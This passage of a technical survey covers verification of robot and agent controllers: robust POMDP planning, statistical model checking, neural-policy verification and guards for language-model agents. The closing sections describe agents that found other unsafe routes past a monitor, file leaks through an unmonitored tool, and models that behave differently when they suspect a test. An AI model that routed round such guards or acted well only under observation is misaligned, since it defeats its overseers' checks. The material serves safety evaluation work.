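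The problem is PSPACE-complete even if the environments are physically identical and only the labels of their states differ, for example when a robot navigates by room signs that someone may have swapped. If the environments differ only in how often a sensor reveals the state, and that rate is the same in every state within each environment, the problem stays in NP because the planner only has to solve the environment with the lowest rate, which is always the worst.

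Limiting the agent's memory can make planning harder. For a blind agent whose memory has fewer states than there are environments, the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The class of such problems lies between NP and PSPACE. With at least as many memory states as environments, the problem is only NP-complete, because the agent can pick one of n lists of actions at random at the start and remember which one it picked. With less memory, it cannot fully coordinate its random choices at different steps.

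### Finding the worst environment for a controller

If the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can find the best robust policy in general, because finding the best policy is already impossible for a single POMDP. In *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025) therefore look for a good finite-state controller and calculate exactly how it performs in its worst environment. They use "hidden-model POMDP" to mean a finite set of POMDPs, one of which is the real environment, though the agent doesn't know which.

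The method first merges the POMDPs into a quotient and combines it with the controller, which leaves open only which variant of the action takes effect at each step. The tool PAYNT then searches this model for the environment in which the controller does worst, without checking the environments one by one.

The method then repeatedly adjusts the controller's probabilities in ten small steps to improve its result in the worst environment, and looks for the worst environment again. Improving the result in one environment can worsen it in another, so the method keeps the best controller found so far. A better controller may exist, but the worst-case result is exact for the whole family.

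In a small example, an obstacle is in one of three rows, and wind sometimes blows the robot south. The robot senses only whether there is an obstacle in its current row. A controller designed for an obstacle in one row hits the obstacle at least once on average when it is in another row. The method found a controller with two memory states whose expected number of collisions is at most 0.02 in all three environments.

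The largest test family had 131,000 POMDPs. The other methods could not handle that many, so each worked on random subsets of ten. In the worst of the 131,000 environments, their controllers scored at most 64% of what the new method's controller scored. On two smaller families, with 140 and 1,600 members, some of the other methods did slightly better than the new one. A random subset of a small family is more likely to include the environments that matter.

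### Adding deep reinforcement learning

Each adjustment in this loop requires a calculation over all the states, which becomes too expensive in large environments. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replace this step with a neural network that learns from simulated runs. Their tool, Lexpop, repeats four steps:

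1. Train a recurrent neural network, which has a memory, on a small collection of environments.
2. Extract a finite-state controller that imitates the network.
3. Use PAYNT to find the controller's worst environment in the whole family.
4. Add that environment to the collection.

The table compares the average worst-case results of the two methods after an hour. Higher is better, and the drone's result is a probability of success. Lexpop's figures are for the better of two ways to extract a controller.

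| Family | States | Environments | Galesloot and colleagues | Lexpop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 86 | 6,000 | 299 | 295 |
| Fixed obstacles | 380 | 12,000 | −205 | −218 |
| Drone | 44,000 | 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Moving obstacles | 262,000 | 400 | −2,114 | −87 |

The older method is slightly better on small environments and much worse on large ones. For the last two rows, Hudák and colleagues had to limit it to controllers with a single memory state, because otherwise it could not complete even one round. Lexpop's controllers for these two families averaged between 5 and 10 memory states.

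The choice of training environments matters as much as the network. When Hudák and colleagues added random environments to the drone's training instead of the worst ones, training became unstable and the controllers did much worse in their worst environments.

The exact result applies to the controller, not to the network it imitates. On a large family of environments where the robot has to avoid obstacles, the controller fell further behind the network as the network improved. Hudák and colleagues traced this to the controller's small memory, since a similar network without that limit performed as well as the original. A larger controller might close the gap, but it would take longer to check.

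## Sampling runs and environments

When a state space is too large to search, a checker can simulate the controller many times and count how often it fails. Statistical model checking turns this count into a bound on the probability of failure. The simulator draws random outcomes as needed and stores only the current state. For the 10 × 10 floor with 20 doors, the current state takes 29 bits, whereas calculating the probabilities exactly takes 3.4 gigabytes.

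The method also suits many kinds of system because it mainly needs a simulator. Exact numerical algorithms, by contrast, depend on the class of system, as Legay and Delahaye (2010) point out in *Statistical Model Checking*. In *AS2FM*, Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues (2025) use the statistical method to check complete robot programs, including their communication and timers. In a case study with a robot arm, the check took less than a second and found real problems. The running time grew linearly with model size, although they warn that the method can miss rare cases.

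### How many runs are enough

Suppose each run fails with an unknown probability p, and a fraction p̂ of k independent runs fail. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this fraction is too high by ε or more:

P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2kε²)

The same limit applies to a fraction that is too low, so the chance of an error of at least ε in either direction is at most 2e^(−2kε²). For this to be no more than δ, the number of runs must satisfy

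k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

An error of 0.01 with 95% confidence means ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The formula gives 3.6889 / 0.0002 = 18,444.4, so 18,445 runs are enough.

The number of states does not appear in the formula, because each run gives only one yes-or-no result. A larger environment may make each run longer, but it does not require more runs. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many runs. The planner of Hoerger and colleagues succeeded in 94% of 200 trials, so its true success rate is at least 84%, with 95% confidence.

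*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval instead. This interval uses the exact distribution of the number of failures and needs at most 9,701 runs for the same precision.

They also found that many tools use formulas with a higher error rate than stated. In one test, a large reward occurred about once in 1,000 runs, and the checker used 500 runs to estimate the average reward. The textbook 95% interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time, because 500 runs miss the large reward 61% of the time. When that happens, all the results are the same and the formula returns an interval of zero width. Of ten tools that let the user set the error in advance, only two used a sound method for probabilities by default.

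When a property has no time limit, such as F dock, it is unclear when to stop a run, because a robot that has pushed against a shut door for 1,000 steps might still get through. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, stop a run once it has very probably entered a group of states that it can never leave. To judge this, their algorithm needs to know the smallest probability of any step in the model. If that is 1/1000, a robot that could get through has a probability of up to 0.37 of still being outside after 1,000 attempts, but only up to about 0.05 after 3,000. The algorithm has to remember which states the run has visited, which uses some of the memory that sampling saves.

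### Drawing environments at random

A checker can also draw environments at random and check each one exhaustively. If a share q of all floor plans makes the robot fail, N independent draws all pass with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. For q = 0.01 and N = 299, this probability is 0.0495. So if 299 floor plans all pass, the failing share is below 1% with 95% confidence.

The family of 2¹⁰⁰ floor plans therefore needs only 299 checks, the same as a family of a million. But 1% of that family is still about 10²⁸ plans. To show that fewer than one in a million fail, the checker needs 2,995,731 passes, or roughly 3/q. (Hoeffding's inequality would require 1.8 trillion draws for an error of one in a million, because it has to allow for any number of failures.)

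The company must choose the controller before it samples the floors. If it tests 100 controllers that each fail on 1% of floors, about five will pass all 299 checks by luck. If it repairs a controller after a failure, it needs a new sample, because the repair may work only on the floors in the old one.

### How the assumptions can fail

The calculation assumes that the draws are independent. If the 299 floors come from ten office towers, and the floors within each tower are nearly identical, the sample contains only about ten independent draws. Ten passes would then show only that the failing share is below 26%.

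Runs can also share a hidden cause. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task with several milestones. In one example with two milestones, an attempt at either succeeds with probability r. If the attempts are independent, one attempt at each milestone completes the task with probability r². But if one hidden factor makes all the attempts in a campaign succeed or all of them fail, the probability is r. For r = 1/100, the hidden factor raises the risk from one in 10,000 to one in 100.

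The environments where the robot is used must also follow the distribution that was sampled. Suppose the robot fails on every floor with a ramp, and 0.5% of the floors in the company's collection have one. It is then true that "fewer than 1% fail" in the collection, and a sample of 299 floors includes no ramps 22% of the time. But if the robot is used in hospitals where 40% of floors have ramps, it fails on 40% of the floors there.

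A guarantee can hold despite some change of this kind. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) derives controllers from sampled environments and guarantees one controller an average success rate of 77.6%. It also gives bounds that remain valid if the distribution of obstacle sizes changes, as long as the new distribution stays within a set distance of the old one. Relying on these bounds therefore requires knowing that the new distribution is within that distance.

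What testers can conclude also depends on what counts as a run. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an agent that failed ten out of ten attempts at each of four milestones. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of completing the whole task in 169 attempts is at most 1%, with 97.5% confidence. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that 1% limit for only ten attempts. The testers also start the agent in prepared states, so their results do not show whether it would do better in the states it reaches in use.

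A simulator needs a rule for resolving every nondeterministic choice. Suppose the robot passes 20 doors, someone may shut any of them before it arrives, and the robot drives onto the stairs only if all 20 are shut. A simulator that tosses a fair coin for each door produces this failure once in 1,048,576 runs on average, so a set of 18,445 runs has a 98% chance of missing it. A person who wants to cause the failure can do so every time by shutting all 20 doors. Budde and colleagues used this kind of random choice in their experiments, so their results describe an environment that chooses at random.

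A checker could also sample different rules for the person's behaviour. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, note that this gives only one-sided bounds, and comes close to the best achievable value only if good rules are common. For the robot, the checker could show that a person can raise the chance of failure by at least a certain amount, but it couldn't rule out a worse rule that it never drew.

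### Rare failures

Suppose a lost robot fails if it reaches the stairs. To get there it has to pass through six doorways, and at each one it has a one in ten chance of going on instead of finding its way back. The probability of failure is therefore 10⁻⁶, and 6,000 complete simulated runs would contain no failures 99.4% of the time.

Importance splitting divides the rare event into stages that are not rare:

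1. Simulate 1,000 runs from the start until each robot passes the first doorway or finds its way back. Save the state of every robot that gets through, which will be about 100 of them.
2. Start 1,000 new runs from these saved states, and save the states of the robots that pass the second doorway.
3. Continue in the same way up to the stairs, and multiply the six fractions.

This takes 6,000 short runs. If the saved states at each doorway are similar, the standard error is about 23% of the true value.

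The method depends on a good measure of how close a state is to failure and a suitable number of stages. With too few stages, most runs end before reaching the next one, and with too many, the bookkeeping takes too long. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and Carnevali, 2026) describes a common automatic measure, which counts the fewest steps from each state to failure. This count can miss important information. In the paper's example, a system with a backup power supply fails only if components break in a certain order, so its distance from failure depends on the timers as well as on which components are working. The robot's distance from its charger also does not show how close it is to being stranded unless the measure includes the battery.

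Importance sampling instead makes the failure more likely in the simulation and gives each failed run a smaller weight to correct for this. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* compares importance sampling and splitting tools on a model of queues. For an overflow with probability 9.23 · 10⁻¹⁰, the importance sampling tool DFTRES returned 9.2 · 10⁻¹⁰ within a minute, with a much smaller margin of error than the splitting tools. For a related question with the answer 9.0 · 10⁻⁸, it returned 1.3 · 10⁻⁸ ± 0.5 · 10⁻⁸ after half an hour, which is too low by a factor of seven. The splitting tool MODES returned 9.1 · 10⁻⁸ ± 0.3 · 10⁻⁸. A narrow confidence interval is therefore weak evidence that an estimate is accurate if the simulation may have missed an important way to fail.

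Researchers have begun to apply splitting to language models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses it to estimate the probability of behaviour so rare that ordinary sampling would usually give an estimate of zero.

An exhaustive checker's labelling algorithm follows a step with probability 10⁻⁹ in the same way as one with probability 1/2, provided the state space fits into memory.

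### Environments with unknown parameters

In many applications, the probabilities inside each environment are also unknown. A drone may face different winds each day, and its designers can only observe flights on some of those days. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) gives a guarantee that covers uncertainty about both which environment the agent will face and the probabilities inside it.

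One study draws 600 environments and uses half to learn a policy. In each of the other 300, it simulates up to a million flights and calculates an interval for every unknown transition probability. The worst combination of values within these intervals gives a lower bound on the policy's success rate in that environment. The lowest of the 300 bounds becomes the guaranteed performance, and a theorem limits the risk that the policy does worse in a new environment.

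The drone's guaranteed success rate was 0.71. With 99% confidence, the policy does worse than that in at most 2.7% of environments. When tested in 1,000 new environments, it did worse in 0.3%. The 2.7% limit would fall to about 1.5% if the success rate in each of the 300 environments were known exactly rather than estimated from flights.

The designers can raise the guaranteed performance by ignoring the worst environments in the sample, but this also raises the limit on the risk, to 5.2% if they ignore five and 7.5% if they ignore ten. The limits don't depend on the number of states, but they are guaranteed only if future days come from the same distribution as the sampled ones.

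When the same wind affects many transitions, Schnitzer and colleagues pool the observations to get narrower intervals. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) also learns models with shared parameters and looks for policies that are robust to the remaining uncertainty.

### What each guarantee rules out

The table compares three ways to check that the patrol robot stays off the stairs.

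| Method | If no failure appears | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 299 random runs on one floor | With 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of runs fail | Rare failures, or a person who causes them |
| 299 random floors, each checked exhaustively | With 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of floors allow any failure | Unusual floors |
| All floors and all runs checked | No floor allows any failure | Anything the model omits |

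If 10,000 robots each make 100 runs a day, the fleet makes a million runs a day. A failure rate just under 1% would mean nearly 10,000 failures a day, and even a rate of one in a million would mean about one. Whether that is acceptable depends on the failure, since it may be fine for a robot to dock late but not to fall down the stairs.

Sampling has an advantage in the last row of the table, because the test runs can take place in real buildings. Such runs include the effects of worn wheels and ageing batteries, which a model may omit. A few hundred of them can be more informative than an exhaustive check of an inaccurate model.

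### Learning a strategy and then checking it

A designer can also use sampling to find a controller and an exhaustive search to check it. Gu and colleagues' earlier work on the autonomous quarry restricted the vehicles to a learned plan. Gu, Jensen and colleagues, in *Verifiable Strategy Synthesis for Multiple Autonomous Agents*, extend this to tasks and journeys of uncertain length:

1. Simulate the vehicles with random choices and random durations.
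2. Use the runs that finish all the tasks in time to score each action in each state. This is Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, which rewards actions that led to faster completion.
3. Let the model checker follow the highest-scoring actions, but explore every possible duration.
4. If the check fails, learn from more runs and try again.

The check visits only the states that the vehicles can reach under the strategy. It does not use the random durations, so a wrong guess about their probabilities cannot make an incorrect strategy pass.

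The comparison below is with UPPAAL TIGA, which searches exhaustively for a strategy. The quarry has three locations and three tasks, and the laptop has 16 gigabytes of memory.

| Agents | Exhaustive search | Learning, then checking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22 seconds | 0.57 seconds |
| 4 | 18.1 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| 5 | 53.8 minutes | 38.2 seconds |
| 6 | out of memory | 7.9 minutes |

A second version, with a learning program outside the model checker, took 14.8 minutes for six agents.

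Adding locations and tasks reverses the result. With two agents, ten locations and ten tasks, the exhaustive search took 3.9 seconds and learning took 33.7 minutes. Fewer than 10% of the attempts produced a strategy that covers every possible duration. Gu and colleagues explain that random runs rarely finish that many tasks, and their program learns only from the runs that do. Sampling therefore has the same difficulty finding successful runs here as it has finding rare failures.

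In *Formal Methods for Scalable Synthesis and Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Gu (2022) describes the learning method as sound but not complete, so it may fail to find a correct strategy even when one exists.

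## Agents run by programs, neural networks and language models

The strategies that Gu and colleagues learned for the quarry are tables that score each action in each state, so a checker can look up what a vehicle will do. Many agents have no such table. A program, neural network or language model computes each action as the agent runs, so a checker must determine the possible actions another way.

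### Programs with beliefs and goals

In this field, a rational agent is a program that keeps explicit lists of its beliefs, goals and intentions, which are the goals it is currently pursuing. These lists are its memory state. Its rules specify what to do given a goal and a set of beliefs. For example, a rule might send the patrol robot to the lower door if its goal is to dock and it believes the upper door is shut.

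*Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes a way to check such programs without modelling the world around them. The model checker runs the agent's actual program on a modified Java virtual machine, which can return to an earlier choice and try another option. Whenever the program reads its sensors, the checker tries every combination of readings they could send. Successive readings need not be physically consistent, so a door can be open in one, shut in the next and open in the third. A program that passes the check behaves correctly whatever the real environment does, as long as the sensors send only the kinds of readings included in the check.

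The unrestricted environment needs no states of its own, but it adds a lot of branching. A robot with sensors on 20 doors can receive 1,048,576 combinations of readings each time it reads them.

The method proves claims about the agent's choices given its beliefs. A claim might be "the robot never chooses a move that it believes leads to the stairs", rather than "the robot never reaches the stairs". In one example, a rescue robot searches a 3 × 3 grid for a buried person. The checker proved that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty.

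Another example is a program for unmanned aircraft that must follow the rules of the air. One rule requires an aircraft to turn right if another approaches head-on, and a second requires it to make its turns to the left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise. The unrestricted environment can present both situations at once, so a check can also reveal conflicts between the rules.

### A satellite with faulty thrusters

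*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* reports a larger case, a program that steers a satellite to its place in a formation. The satellite has three thrusters, each with a spare fuel line.

| Possible faults | What the checker proved | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | If planning and manoeuvres succeed, the satellite eventually believes it is in position | 33 | 10 seconds |
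| One thruster may break | The same, if switching fuel lines also works | 2,890 | 7 minutes 19 seconds |
| All three may break | If planning succeeds, it eventually believes it is in position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 hour 18 minutes 42 seconds |

In the last case, the checker handled only 3.5 states per second. PRISM processed more than 300,000 per second on the drone models, but it did not have to run a complete agent program to find each new state. When the researchers tried to prove the stronger claim in the second row for all three thrusters, the model became too large to build in a reasonable time.

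They also had to limit what the environment could send. In these checks, the satellite had one target position instead of eight and received no messages, and readings could change only when it acted. "Unrestricted" therefore means the environment can send any combination of inputs from a stated list.

The checks still found faults that simulation and physical tests had missed. For example, if the program received a report of a broken thruster after abandoning the manoeuvre, it had no suitable plan.

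### From beliefs to the physical world

A satellite can believe it is in position when it is not. If the patrol robot's camera mistakes the top of the stairs for a dark carpet, the robot can fall without choosing a move it believes to be dangerous. Fisher and colleagues accept this limit because no model of the real world is exact. They compare the agent to a human pilot, whom we expect to make competent decisions with the information available. Checking whether the agent's beliefs are accurate requires other methods.

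A proof about an agent's beliefs can support a conclusion about the world with added assumptions. To conclude that the rescue robot will find the person, the researchers had to assume that its sensors and motors work correctly and that the person stays in one place. Without the last assumption, the proof fails because the person could keep moving to cells the robot has already searched.

The same division of work applies to a car with adaptive cruise control. Other researchers had proved that a particular formula for the distance between cars prevents collisions. The agent checker then proved that the program accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. Together, the two proofs rule out collisions only if the car calculates the distance correctly and the real cars behave as the first proof assumes.

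### A network inside every step

A neural network has no readable rules. If it has no memory, the agent adds nothing to the state space, and the checker can find the agent's action in any state by running the network and taking the action with the highest score. A checker that stores states one by one needs one run per state.

Verification becomes difficult when there are too many states to visit separately. Symbolic methods and abstraction reduce the work by treating many states together, but the checker must then determine whether the network selects a given action in at least one state of a set.

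In the simplest common type of network, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A formula for the network therefore has two cases per neuron. A network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each has 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 · 10³⁸) combinations of cases, although a good solver can rule out most of them without trying them.

Many tools check only one decision at a time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes these as the most mature tools. They can show, for example, that a network never chooses "forward" when there is an obstacle directly ahead, even if the sensor readings are slightly wrong. But such a check does not cover what happens after the decision, so a robot can pass it at every step and still drive into a corridor that it has too little battery to leave.

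### Predicate abstraction for neural policies

*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) checks whole runs of a neural policy. The method merges states that agree on predicates such as b ≥ d into abstract states. It includes a step from abstract state A to abstract state B only if A contains a state in which the network chooses an action that can lead into B.

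Each possible step requires a query about the network, and exact queries are slow. The method therefore first checks, without the network, whether the action could lead from A to B. If it could, the method adds the network but treats whole-number variables as real numbers, because a fast specialised solver exists for that case. If the query has no solution in real numbers, it can't have one in whole numbers. If the solver returns a battery level b of 2.5, the method runs the solver again, once with b ≤ 2 and once with b ≥ 3.

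The networks in the tests had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. Checking every reachable state separately took less than a second for a small racing game but ran out of memory on all the other tasks. Bounded model checking needs a copy of the network for every step of the run, and outside the racing game it checked at most seven steps in 12 hours.

Adding the network sometimes made the abstraction faster to compute. With many predicates, ignoring everything the policy never does saved more time than the queries took.

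In 2022 the researchers still had to supply the predicates by hand. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) finds them automatically by counterexample-guided refinement. The refinement must handle a new kind of spurious counterexample. Suppose an abstract state contains two cells, and the network goes east from the first and north from the second. The abstract run continues east, but the real robot arrives in the second cell and goes north. The method then adds a predicate that separates the two cells, such as "the robot is west of column 7".

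The table shows how long the method took to prove policies safe, except where it found a violation. "Costs" means that the network also takes into account how often moving each block has failed. A dash means that the method produced no result within 12 hours.

| Task | 2 × 16 neurons | 2 × 32 neurons | 2 × 64 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 9 seconds | 13 seconds | 82 seconds |
| 6 blocks | 4.3 minutes | 4.7 minutes | 1.6 hours |
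| 8 blocks | 8.1 hours | – | – |
| 8 sliding tiles | unsafe, 4.7 minutes | 11.1 hours | 11.7 hours |
| 4 blocks, costs | 6.2 minutes | 10.1 minutes | 7.0 hours |
| 6 blocks, costs | 40 minutes | 22 minutes | – |

In the full test of 27 policies, the method proved 14 safe, found violations in six and reached no result for the other seven. The general model checker nuXmv found some of the violations faster but could not prove any policy safe.

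These systems are small by the standards of ordinary model checking. Eight numbered blocks have only 394,353 possible arrangements, not counting the record of failed moves. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes that the method also requires access to the network's weights and a formal model of the environment. A company that rents its robot's controller from a supplier may not have either of these.

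*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to actions with known probabilities. The extended method checks whether the probability of reaching a bad state can exceed a given limit, such as 0.5. A counterexample is now a set of runs, so it can also be spurious because it combines runs that need different starting states. For example, two abstract runs might each reach the stairs with probability 0.3, for a total of 0.6, but one requires the upper door to be open at the start and the other requires it to be shut. On probabilistic versions of the earlier tasks, the method found useful upper and lower bounds, while standard probabilistic model checkers solved almost nothing.

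### Networks with memory

A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. If the list has 64 numbers of 32 bits each, it can take up to 2²⁰⁴⁸ values, or about 3 · 10⁶¹⁶. A patrol robot with this memory has an enormous state space even on the 2 × 2 floor.

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, describe how Akintunde and colleagues first approached neural agents by checking properties over a fixed number of steps. They did this for several agents without memory in one study and for a single agent with a recurrent network in another. To handle the memory, they converted the recurrent network into a larger one without memory, whose size grows with the number of steps.

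Hosseini and colleagues study several agents with memory in nondeterministic, partially observable environments. They prove that verification is decidable for a fixed number of steps and undecidable in general for runs of unlimited length. Their model uses exact real numbers, which can have any number of digits, so a few of them can store as much information as a two-counter machine's counters.

Their tool combines a fast method with an exact one. If the robot's position is between 3 and 5 and each number in its memory is between 0 and 1, the fast method calculates ranges that are sure to contain the next position and memory. These ranges may be wider than necessary, so one that includes the stairs doesn't show whether the robot can reach them. In that case, the tool uses an exact solver, which has less work to do because the ranges already determine which case applies to many of the neurons.

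To check a property over runs of unlimited length, the tool looks for a loop that violates the property or an inductive invariant that rules out violations. It was the first tool to verify such properties for agents of this kind. On properties with a fixed number of steps, it was up to ten times faster than earlier tools. The tests used Gymnasium and PettingZoo, two standard collections of reinforcement learning environments.

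### Language models as a source of arbitrary choices

A language model's memory is its context, the text it has read and written so far. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contexts of 1,000 tokens, and real contexts are often much longer. Most possible contexts are gibberish, but nobody has a short formula that describes the rest. The methods above can also take hours to answer a query about a network of 128 neurons, so they cannot handle large language models, which have billions of weights.

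Researchers therefore mostly check what the model is allowed to do. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) review 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. They define a plan as a finite sequence of actions from the agent's set of tools, and a safety property as a temporal-logic formula about that sequence. Because neither definition refers to how the model works inside, a checker can treat the model's choices as arbitrary and assume that it may call any available tool at any moment.

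Suppose a language model steers the patrol robot on the 10 × 10 floor with ten doors, and a small program, the guard, refuses any move onto the stairs. The model being checked can then leave out the language model's contexts. It has only 102,400 combinations of cell and door setting, with five possible moves in each, so the labelling algorithm can easily check G ¬stairs. The proof holds for every language model and every prompt, including prompts with text planted to mislead it.

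The same approach works for software. Suppose an office agent can open files and send email, and the guard blocks email to anyone outside the company once the agent has opened a confidential file. The guard needs one bit of memory to record whether the agent has opened such a file. If the agent also has an upload tool that the guard does not monitor, the checker finds the counterexample "open the file, upload it", because the model allows the agent to take any available action.

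### What the guard cannot prove

Treating the model's choices as arbitrary rarely helps with "eventually" properties. The robot with the guard fails F dock because the model may choose to wait forever. Proving that the robot docks would require either some fact about the model or a guard that takes over after a certain time and drives the robot home.

The proof also depends on an accurate description of the tools. If the office agent has a tool for running code, and that code can reach the internet, the agent can leak the file without calling the email or upload tool. A checker whose model of the code tool omits this connection will wrongly report that the file is safe.

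Agents can also get very little useful work done when rules block individual actions. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents handling customer transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. In a study of household agents, a monitor reduced unsafe actions by 65%. Such monitors are the most mature way to enforce safety, but they guarantee the safety of only single actions or short sequences. Dantas and colleagues found no system that formally guarantees safety for a whole task. They also rate the evidence for seven of their nine main findings as very weak, so the figures may change a lot.

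Someone also has to write the property to be verified. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from ordinary language into the planning language PDDL had the right meaning. If "keep away from the stairs" is mistranslated as "do not stand on the stairs", the guard may let the robot turn round at the edge, even though the proof that the robot obeys the written property is correct.

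A second language model used as the guard can understand instructions that are hard to formalise, but *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that using a neural network as a checker does not make it a sound one. In a coding agent, for instance, a network can propose a patch while ordinary software runs the tests and decides whether to accept it. If another network makes that decision, its approval is only more evidence from a fallible source.

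### Open environments

Unlike the robot's floor, the web has no model. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes state changes on the open web as fundamentally intractable to model. Sites change constantly and pop-ups appear without warning, so in practice researchers class such environments as nondeterministic.

A checker can also let every web page contain anything, as in the unrestricted environment for rational agents. The rule about confidential files still holds, because it concerns only the agent's own tool calls. A claim such as "the agent never orders the same item twice" may no longer hold, because a page can show that an order failed when it went through.

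*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) raised a similar problem for self-driving cars. If the model lets other traffic do anything, the checker reports so many impossible accidents that its results are useless. To rule these out, someone has to state what other drivers will not do, and it may be impossible even to list all the variables that matter.

### When the agent suspects a test

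Because formal guarantees cover so little of what a language model does, developers rely heavily on tests. Test results are evidence about ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both settings, and some models can recognise or suspect that they are being tested.

Suppose the company always tests its robot on floors with yellow tape, and the controller has learned to avoid the stairs only where it sees tape. The robot will pass any number of tests, even if the floor plans are a perfect random sample of the customers' buildings. But those tests don't show that it will avoid the stairs in real runs, where it never sees tape.

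Suspicion has a similar effect even if the model is often unsure whether it is being tested. In the earlier calculation, 299 straight passes showed, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. If the model suspected a test in nine out of ten of those runs, only about 30 runs show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and 30 passes show only that its failure rate in that case is below 10%. This also assumes that the testers can tell which runs aroused no suspicion, and that those runs resemble ordinary use in other ways. Repeating the same test helps little if nearly all the runs look like tests to the model.

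The error can go in either direction. A model that treats a situation as a probable test may be more careful than usual, or it may take a risk that it would avoid if it treated the consequences as real.

A proof about the guard does not have this weakness, because it holds even if the model behaves perfectly in every test and then tries every forbidden action once deployed.
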